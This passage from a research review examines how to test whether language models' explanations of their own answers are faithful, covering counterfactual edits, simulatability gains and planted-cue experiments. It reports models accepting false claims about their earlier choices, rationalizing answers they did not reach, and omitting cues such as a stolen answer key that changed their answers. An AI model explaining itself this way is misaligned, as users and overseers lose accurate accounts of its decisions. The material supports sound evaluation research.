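If the tester asks for an explanation in the same conversation, the model can reread the question, its answer and any reasons it gave. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much models depend on this by calmly telling 15 of them that they had preferred the response they had rejected, then asking them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent. When the first reply gave the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although six models still almost never accepted the claim. A model's apparent memory of its reasons may therefore come from rereading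 them in the conversation.

The earlier exchange can also bias later answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tend to stick to an earlier answer they can see, but much less so when told that another model gave it. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change to a given target, and then had them answer the edited input. On a task about people's incomes, Llama 70B's edits produced the target 67 percent of the time in a fresh session and 99 percent of the time with the earlier exchange in view. For Mistral 24B on math problems, the figures were 0 and 86 percent. Sometimes the earlier exchange lowered the rate instead, as when Llama 70B fell from 90 to 77 percent on a set of hypothetical decisions.

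It therefore makes sense to ask for the explanation in the original conversation and test it in new ones. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, recommend a new session for the same reason, since a model might otherwise give the target answer only because the conversation asked for it. A tester can also start a new session, show the model the question without the answer, and ask for the rule, so that the model can't tailor the rule to the answer.

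### One case or a class of cases

If a model sorts support tickets, you can ask it about one decision ("Why did you mark this ticket urgent?") or ask for its general rule ("How do you decide which tickets are urgent?"). *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) used the second kind of question. It showed GPT-4 labeled sets of objects, had it state the rule it had inferred and label new objects, and checked whether the rule gave the same labels as GPT-4 did. A general rule is easier to test because it applies to more cases, but the model may describe a sensible policy that it doesn't follow. Asking both questions can expose a contradiction like the one in GPT-4's translations.

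Some explanations can be tested by giving the model an altered version of the original text. Madsen and colleagues asked models for the smallest edit that would reverse a decision, for the words they needed to decide, or for a copy of the text with those words blanked out. In one case, Llama2 70B rejected a résumé for a senior software job. When asked for an edit that would reverse the decision, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science, and in a new session it accepted the edited résumé.

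A model can make such a test too easy by changing far more of the input than it needs to. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to do this by default, so the edit changes the decision but shows little about where the decision boundary lies. Asking the model to think more doesn't reliably fix this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), asking for a rationale first led to smaller edits that were closer to the reasons people gave, but these edits changed the model's decision less often.

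### Turning an account into claims that can fail

Suppose the model marks a ticket urgent and explains: "The customer can't log in and has a report due today. I checked whether the problem was blocking their work before I looked at the deadline." This explanation contains claims about the ticket, the causes of the decision, the rule and the steps.

| Claim | Test | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket contains both facts | Read the ticket | Both are there |
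| The login problem mattered | Change it to a request for a larger font | Not urgent |
| The deadline mattered | Move it to next month | Not urgent |
| The rule covers similar tickets | Another customer can't open a file needed for a meeting today | Urgent |
| Nothing else mattered much | Change the customer's name or remove the exclamation marks | Still urgent |
| The model considered the obstacle first | Examine its written reasoning or activations | It assesses the obstacle before using the deadline |

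The predictions about the two causes assume that the model needs both. If either is enough, the ticket stays urgent unless both change. The tester should ask the model which it meant, or choose a reading before testing. Otherwise, the tester can make almost any result fit. The claim that nothing else mattered is the least certain, because a short explanation may leave out minor causes. The claim about steps concerns the internal computation, and a model that considered the deadline first could give all the same answers.

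Claims about the input are the easiest to check, and they are often false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates and name something missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact. The model may still have acted on that reason if it misread the profile. Asking directly for a complaint raised the share of answers containing one from 20.8 to 72.5 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 68 percent. In one of three test designs, adding the fact the model had called missing made it switch to that candidate more often than adding something irrelevant did. The other two designs did not clearly show this effect.

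*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives a prompt for automating this work, which instructs a model to split an account into separate claims and state which results would support or count against each one. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also set numerical thresholds. Each claim is a prediction that a specific edit will change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between.

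In the main example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function can return 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled it. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1.

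### Whether the answer follows

The weakest test uses only the original case. The tester removes any sentence that states the answer, such as "so the ticket is urgent", and asks a judge, either a person or another model, which answer the rest supports. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model answer the question from a given explanation, and another for having a model rewrite the explanation to support a different answer. The rewritten version is a useful control because a judge that still gives the original answer after reading it is relying on its own view of the question.

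The judge should not see the answer or rate whether it is correct. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged answers to questions that involved images. Adding a plausible explanation made them reject wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often on average. When a plausible explanation was added, they accepted 36 to 39 percent of the answers they had previously called definitely incorrect, compared with 10 percent when the added text gave no support.

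### Measuring how far an explanation supports the answer

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) turns this test into a score. The score is based on the idea that an explanation should not support an answer and its opposite equally well. In the paper's example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is genuine and why the same review is fake, and cites its very positive language both times.

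The score uses *weight of evidence*, which *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) defines as the change that evidence makes to the log-odds of a hypothesis. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the model assigns to its answer before reading the explanation, and *p*₁ the probability it assigns afterwards. With two possible answers, the score is

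log [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − log [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]. Suppose the model gives "genuine" a probability of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. If reading the explanation raises this to 97 percent, or about 32 to 1, the score is about 2.1 with natural logarithms. If the probability falls to 60 percent, the score is about −1.0.

One could instead use Bayes' rule to compare how likely the model is to write the explanation given each answer. Zhao and Daumé avoided this because probabilities of whole texts are less reliable and depend on length.

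The paper counts scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent. On two sets of hotel and product reviews, 61.7 percent of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75.4 percent from Llama-2 and 85.6 percent from Mistral scored below 0. The paper summarizes these results as more than 62 percent.

The score measures a change in confidence, so these results don't show that the opposite answer followed from most explanations. Mistral's average score on hotel reviews was −5.6. For a model that started at 99.9 percent confidence, that would mean a drop to about 79 percent, which wouldn't change its answer. Zhao and Daumé had trained the models to classify these reviews well, so many probabilities may have been close to 100 percent from the start. Even irrelevant text might lower such high confidence. Scoring irrelevant text would show how much of the effect comes from the explanations.

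To improve the models' explanations, they then sampled 80 for each review, ranked them by score and trained the models to prefer high-scoring ones.

| Model | Hotel reviews, before | Hotel reviews, after | Product reviews, before | Product reviews, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | −4.4 | −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 0.1 |

Every average rose, but only two passed 2 and three stayed below 0. The paper reports gains of 43.1 to 292.3 percent. Yi-1.5 had the largest percentage gain, rising from 1.3 to 5.1, but Llama-2 gained more points, rising from −3.9 to 2.7. Because the training rewarded the score directly, a higher score alone doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. However, the explanations also helped other models learn to predict the explaining model's answers, which is some separate evidence of greater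 faithfulness.

### Asking for the rule and the answer separately

In these tests the model writes its explanation with the answer already in its context. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, avoided this by asking a model for the next number in a sequence in one session and for the rule in another. They used sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4*x* + 3, starting from *x* = 1, but with another 15 if the rule is to compute 3*x* and set its last two binary digits to 1, starting from *x* = 2.

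The rule produced both the sequence and the model's next number 67 percent of the time for text-davinci-003, 75 percent for GPT-3.5 and 82 percent for GPT-4. If the models had chosen among the valid answers at random, the expected rate would have been 8.5 to 15 percent. The models thus tended to use the same interpretation in both sessions. Text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities were available, still almost always ranked other valid continuations above invalid ones.

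Some mismatches probably occurred because GPT-4 had trouble writing the rule. On sequences with only one valid rule, it gave the right next number 79 percent of the time but the right rule only 59 percent of the time. A rule that matches the answer doesn't show that the model used that rule. The model could get 19 by adding 4 to the last number and still report 4*x* + 3, which describes the same sequence but a different computation.

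### Why failing is more informative than passing

An explanation that passes the weakest test may still be wrong about every other case. In the ticket example, each of the two causes can be present or absent, so there are four kinds of ticket and 16 possible rules for marking them urgent. Eight of those rules fit the original answer. With five causes instead of two, more than two billion rules would fit it.

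Models can also write an explanation that fits an answer they didn't reach. In one of Wu's examples, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B and criticized A as "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was then told that it had chosen A, it explained why A was better. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) inserted a wrong verdict about a factual claim and had a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, write the justification around it. The model defended the wrong verdict in half of the cases, using faulty logic (37 percent) or invented facts (13 percent). *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) asked models to justify answers they had just changed. In most replies, the models argued from the content of the question, which revealed little about what had caused the change.

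In another 44 percent of the diffusion model's cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. The mismatch was a sign that the verdict had not come from the stated reasoning. More generally, an explanation can't be a complete and correct statement of a model's decision rule if applying it to the original input gives a different answer from the model's. Showing this doesn't require testing any other inputs.

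A tester should first rule out simpler reasons for a failure. The answer may vary between runs, or the explanation may leave out an assumption behind the answer, which a follow-up question can bring out. A different prompt might also have produced a better explanation, as Madsen and colleagues point out. The software that reads the answers can also be at fault. In 17.1 percent of the checkable responses, an early version of Rastogi's program recorded as the answer the option that the model had just rejected. That version would have led to six apparent effects instead of four.

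## Testing whether the explanation helps predict other answers

An explanation can fit the original answer and still be wrong about every other input, so the next check uses other inputs. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it, and the tester compares both predictions with the model's actual answer to the related question. If the explanation describes the model's decision rule, it should make the predictions more accurate. Researchers call how well an explanation supports such predictions its *counterfactual simulatability*. The observer, or *predictor*, can be a person or another language model.

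### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea to explanations that language models write in their own words. In one example, a user asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not common there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but it says the opposite.

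To test whether a model's explanations help predict its other answers, researchers had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer the explanation implied for each question, using general knowledge to fill any gaps. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the answer to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" is yes, because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation were "Omnivores can eat meat", it wouldn't imply an answer, and the question would be dropped. On a set of yes-or-no questions, more than 40 percent of the related questions were dropped for this reason.

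Let *R* be the set of related questions that remain, *f*(*x*′) the model's answer to one of them, and *g*(*x*′) the answer that the explanation implies. Then

precision = the share of questions in *R* for which *g*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*′),

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions in *R*.

"Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider variety of questions. Judging explanations by precision alone would favor those that cover only near-copies of the original question.

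| Task | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, explaining afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, explaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, but precision was about the same whether the models explained before or after answering. In a poster, Chen and colleagues also report that human-written explanations were far more precise than the models'. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (about 0.02), although people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.38. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to improve precision.

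The test can at least detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. But we can't tell from a precision of 80 percent how much the explanation contributed, because if a model answers yes to 80 percent of the related questions, someone who always guesses yes will also be right 80 percent of the time without reading anything.

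### Measuring the gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues subtract what the predictor could do without the explanation. Let *A*₀ be the predictor's accuracy when it sees only the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and *A*₁ its accuracy when it also sees the explanation. The *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

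If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it adds 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 9/30 = 0.30. Out of 1,000 predictions, errors fall from 300 to 210. That drop of 90 is a net figure, since the explanation may have, for example, corrected 120 wrong predictions and made 30 right ones wrong. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no net benefit, and a negative score means the predictor did worse after reading the explanation.

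The score becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If the predictor starts at 95 percent, one extra percentage point, which could easily be luck, changes the score by 0.20. At 70 percent it changes the score by 0.03.

The study covered 18 models, including leading ones from January 2026, and seven datasets. In six datasets, the models used records about people to predict things like heart disease, income or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of related questions, and the researchers averaged the results over five predictor models.

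| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Pairs on which all five predictors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

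Every model's explanations helped predict its other answers, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not reliably better.

Some of the shortfall arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers had two models answer the related questions many times, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the most common answer. That score was 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, so random variation accounts for about a third of Qwen's distance from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's.

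The score also depends on which model is predicting. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, a score of 0.34. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, a score of 0.23, because it could already work out more without help. The comparison is rough, since Gemini made only about a sixth as many predictions. A tester comparing two models' explanations should use the same predictors for both.

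### Explanations that mislead

The last column of the table counts what the researchers call *highly misleading* explanations, those after which all five predictors were wrong. For GPT-5.2, these cases make up about 43 percent of all wrong predictions. If the predictors' errors were independent, all five would almost never be wrong together, so something about these cases causes the shared errors. The explanation isn't always the cause, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without it and cases in which the model's second answer was a fluke.

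GPT-5.2's dilemma about four men and four women is one of these cases. After reading its reason for staying on course, all five predictors expected the car to stay on course again when the genders were swapped. GPT-5.2 had it swerve instead, so its stated principle fits only the first answer.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and said that her occupation was the main reason. When the description changed to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned less. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. At least one of them seems to have affected the prediction, but we can't tell which because both changed at once.

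Explanations can score well on average but fail on a whole subject. The average score was 0.43 on the diabetes records but only 0.06 on the moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −0.30, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations.

The method works poorly for explanations that attribute an answer to chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked one option arbitrarily because gender should not matter. This may have been true, but checking it would require asking the question repeatedly to see whether the choice varied, and the study collected only one answer to each question.

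### Explanations from another model

A positive score doesn't show that the model's own reasons improved the predictions, because any sensible explanation might help. Without explanations, the predictors predicted a different answer too often. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 18 percent when it had explanations. A good argument for the original answer could reduce these errors even if it came from another source.

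To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They also excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
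| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

(The advantages come from unrounded scores.) In every family, the models' own explanations were better for predicting their answers, even when the other model was stronger. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had joined less than three years earlier, while Claude stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the related question, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about a model's answer when they read that model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

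On average, though, another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain, and switching to the model's own raised prediction accuracy by only about one percentage point. Much of what an explanation conveys seems to be about the problem rather than about the model. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave five models one another's reasoning on medical calculations, after another model had removed any explicit answers. Agreement between the models rose from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, and some of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

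*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's decisions that an outsider can't get from its answers. Access to hidden reasoning can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models produce no hidden reasoning and still had a small advantage. In a summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may be able to introspect or may have learned facts about themselves during training.

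A simpler possibility is that a model that gives weight to length of service when it decides may also tend to mention it when it explains, without using any information about the earlier decision. The comparison also put the outsiders at a disadvantage, because each one had explained its own decision and had not studied the other model's answers. Someone who had seen fifty of those answers might explain the model better than it explains itself. The experiment shows that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but it does not show that an outsider could never find that information.

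### Choosing the related questions

The result depends heavily on which questions the tester treats as related. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes related questions from existing records. Two patients count as related if their descriptions differ in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol (a *Hamming distance* of at most two). The researchers also selected cases so that the related patients included some with heart disease and some without.

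Questions that are too close to the original can miss important parts of the model's rule. Suppose a model predicts heart disease only for patients who are over 60 and have chest pain. For a younger patient without chest pain, changing either feature alone leaves the answer the same. An explanation that mentions neither feature would pass both tests, and only changing the two together would reveal the omission. When changes are very small, a predictor can also do well by repeating the first answer, which leaves little for an explanation to add.

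If the questions are too far apart, an explanation can fail the test even if it is accurate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model decides that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer needs to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which an accurate explanation of the first answer wouldn't mention. When the researchers tested Qwen3-32B with maximum distances of one, three and five features, its score fell with each increase.

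Automatic edits can also produce cases that make no sense. One earlier method, which changes a single feature at a time, produced an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month and a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answers about such people may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones.

Real records avoid this problem, but they can make a false explanation look accurate. Suppose a model relies on how long employees have been at a company, but its explanation cites their age. In real records, older employees will often have been there longer, so the false explanation will still predict many answers. In an artificial case, such as a 55-year-old who joined last month, age and time at the company would predict different answers.

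Testers who write questions with the explanation in view may miss what it leaves out. Chen and colleagues wrote theirs this way to get questions whose answers could be inferred from the explanation. But if an explanation of a lending decision never mentions postcode, questions based on it probably won't vary the postcode, and the omission will go unnoticed. Choosing questions independently of the explanation, as testers do when they use existing records, can reveal such omissions.

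Results from tidy records may not carry over to other kinds of input. On questions about social stereotypes that a language model had edited, Qwen3-32B scored 0.09 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.03, compared with about 0.35 on the main datasets. Karvonen and colleagues tested three activation-reading tools, rather than the model's own explanations, on behaviors found in real use. None of the tools helped a predictor that already had access to the conversation.

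### Leaked answers and unused explanations

An explanation can help a predictor by revealing the answer. If a model writes "the customer can't work, so the ticket is urgent", anyone who reads this can tell that it marked the ticket urgent. Chen and colleagues point out that several earlier studies had this problem because they tested each explanation on the input it explained. Using a related question avoids the most obvious form of this problem, but the explanation may still contain facts that answer the new question.

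Predictors can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50 percent of the time. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the names of the labels scored above 70 percent, so they must have given the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40 percent of its mistakes.

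Adding explanations changed few predictions, even when the explanations were very different from each other. One method associated the label "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Predictors averaged 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped more on difficult tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

One possible remedy is to state the predictor's task explicitly. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also uses normalized simulatability gain, and its prompt tells the predictor to predict the AI's behavior and not to answer the question itself. However, when Poché and colleagues added an instruction to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell.

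Hiding the names of the labels creates a new problem, because an explanation can then help a predictor just by revealing them. If the labels are "Class_0" and "Class_1", a predictor can't use its knowledge of professions until it works out which label means what. Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that only linked each hidden label to its real name. It beat every genuine method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier decides.

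Subtracting a baseline measured without the explanation solves part of the problem, because a predictor that doesn't use the explanation then shows no gain, however accurate it is. But a gain over this baseline could come from either a useful account or a leaked answer. To distinguish the two, the tester needs to compare the explanation with a text that contains only the likely leak, or with an explanation from another model. This comparison would matter even more if developers trained models to raise the score, because models could then earn reward by leaking answers.

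### People as predictors

Most of these results come from language models predicting other language models' answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The study collected 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question.

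| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

With the explanations, people's overall accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalized gain of only 0.05. Hong and Roth note that the study was too small to measure such small effects well. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, as the explanations made people feel that they understood GPT-4.

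Participants' comments suggest when explanations help and when they mislead. One explanation mentioned a program that gives eligible students free or cheap school lunches, and a participant could apply the eligibility condition directly to a follow-up question about who is guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people away from a correct guess. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

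Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess and may have guessed more often once they had an explanation. On the questions people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their task was to judge what an explanation implied. An improvement in a model's predictions is therefore weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

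### Comparing stated reasons with measured influences

Besides the model's own account, an explanation can come from *feature attribution*, in which a program changes parts of the input, measures how much each change affects the output, and reports the most influential parts. A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), put such results into words ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences...") and compared them with the models' own explanations.

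The test used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini was given the passage and predicted the answers of three small models. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
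| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped much more in predicting other answers than the explanation the model gave after answering. GPT-4o-mini's more fluent rewrites were among the least useful.

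Reasoning written before the answer helped prediction most, but partly, perhaps, because it can give away the answer to the related question. One related question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a date. The model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which practically answers the related question. After reading it, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would say there was no answer. Llama's reasoning also added an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini predicted the other two models' answers, about three-quarters of the 24.0 points it added for Llama's own.

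Other studies don't show the same advantage for reasoning. Chen and colleagues found little difference between reasoning and later explanations, and in Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, later explanations did slightly better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that Qwen 3 models gave users were more helpful than their hidden reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The best format seems to depend on the task, so a tester should test the kind of explanation that users will see.

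### What a positive result establishes

If an explanation improves predictions by more than a leak or another model's explanation would, it contains information about the model's decision rule on the inputs tested. It may still be wrong about the internal computation, as when a student who used the carrying shortcut reports doing long multiplication. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat explanations as claims about behavior, which experiments can test without looking inside the model.

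A low score doesn't show that an explanation is false. It may be true but so obvious that the predictor had already guessed the rule. Or it may be accurate but too hard to use, as a printout of the model's weights would be.

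## Changing a suspected cause and seeing whether the explanation names it

An explanation can help an observer predict many answers and still leave out something that affects them. A tester who suspects a particular cause can change it and keep everything else the same. If the answer changes, the cause mattered, and the tester can check whether the explanation names it.

### Planting a cue

The easiest cause to test is one that the tester has added. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 models with publicly available weights:

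1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a cue that points to it, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Count the cue as influential if the model switches to that option.
4. In those cases, check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then switches to D when the prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model's reasoning discusses only chemistry, that reasoning may support D well, but a reader would wrongly expect the model to choose D without the professor's opinion.

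Young credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this kind of test. They found that biased prompts, such as those in which an authority suggests an answer, changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention the bias in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so greater length did not indicate a more complete explanation.

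Other studies got much higher figures for DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the model described the cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 percent. Young suggests that the cues in the new study were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge's definition of acknowledgment was broader. Comparing models within a study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

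Across all 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of 10,276 changed answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, at 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, at 89.9 percent. Model size explained little of the difference. The rate depended on the type of cue and on the method of deciding what counts as an acknowledgment.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to one strict judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
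|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The 43-point gap for the professor cue suggests that models often mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A tester should therefore decide in advance whether to count any reasoning that mentions the cue or only reasoning that presents it as a cause of the answer.

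The result also depends on which text the tester reads. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the cue in their reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing the acknowledgment, but the prompt asked them to "select exactly one answer", so they may have had no reason to explain themselves again. A user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the cue.

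Young compared one run with the cue to one run without it. Some answers change between runs for no clear reason, so a few of the cues counted as influential may have had no effect. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by running each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it. They counted a cue as influential only if it made the suggested answer at least 50 percentage points more common.

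### Scoring influence and mention together

An acknowledgment rate covers only the cases in which the cue changed the answer. A model that cited the cue every time would score 100 percent, even if the cue usually made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that several well-known tests have this gap. Its training reward is based on agreement between whether the cue influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

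In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a user gave an opinion on stories people had posted online about their own behavior, and two Qwen models then judged whether those people had behaved badly. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to explain the verdicts, attributed every one to the user's opinion. It was right only when the opinion had changed the verdict, and because it gave the same explanation every time, its explanations gave no information about when that had happened.

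To detect this, a tester needs to count all four combinations of influence and mention. Here is an example with 100 cases:

| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Cue didn't change the answer | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The *phi coefficient* measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If *a* and *b* are the counts in the first row, and *c* and *d* those in the second, then

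φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

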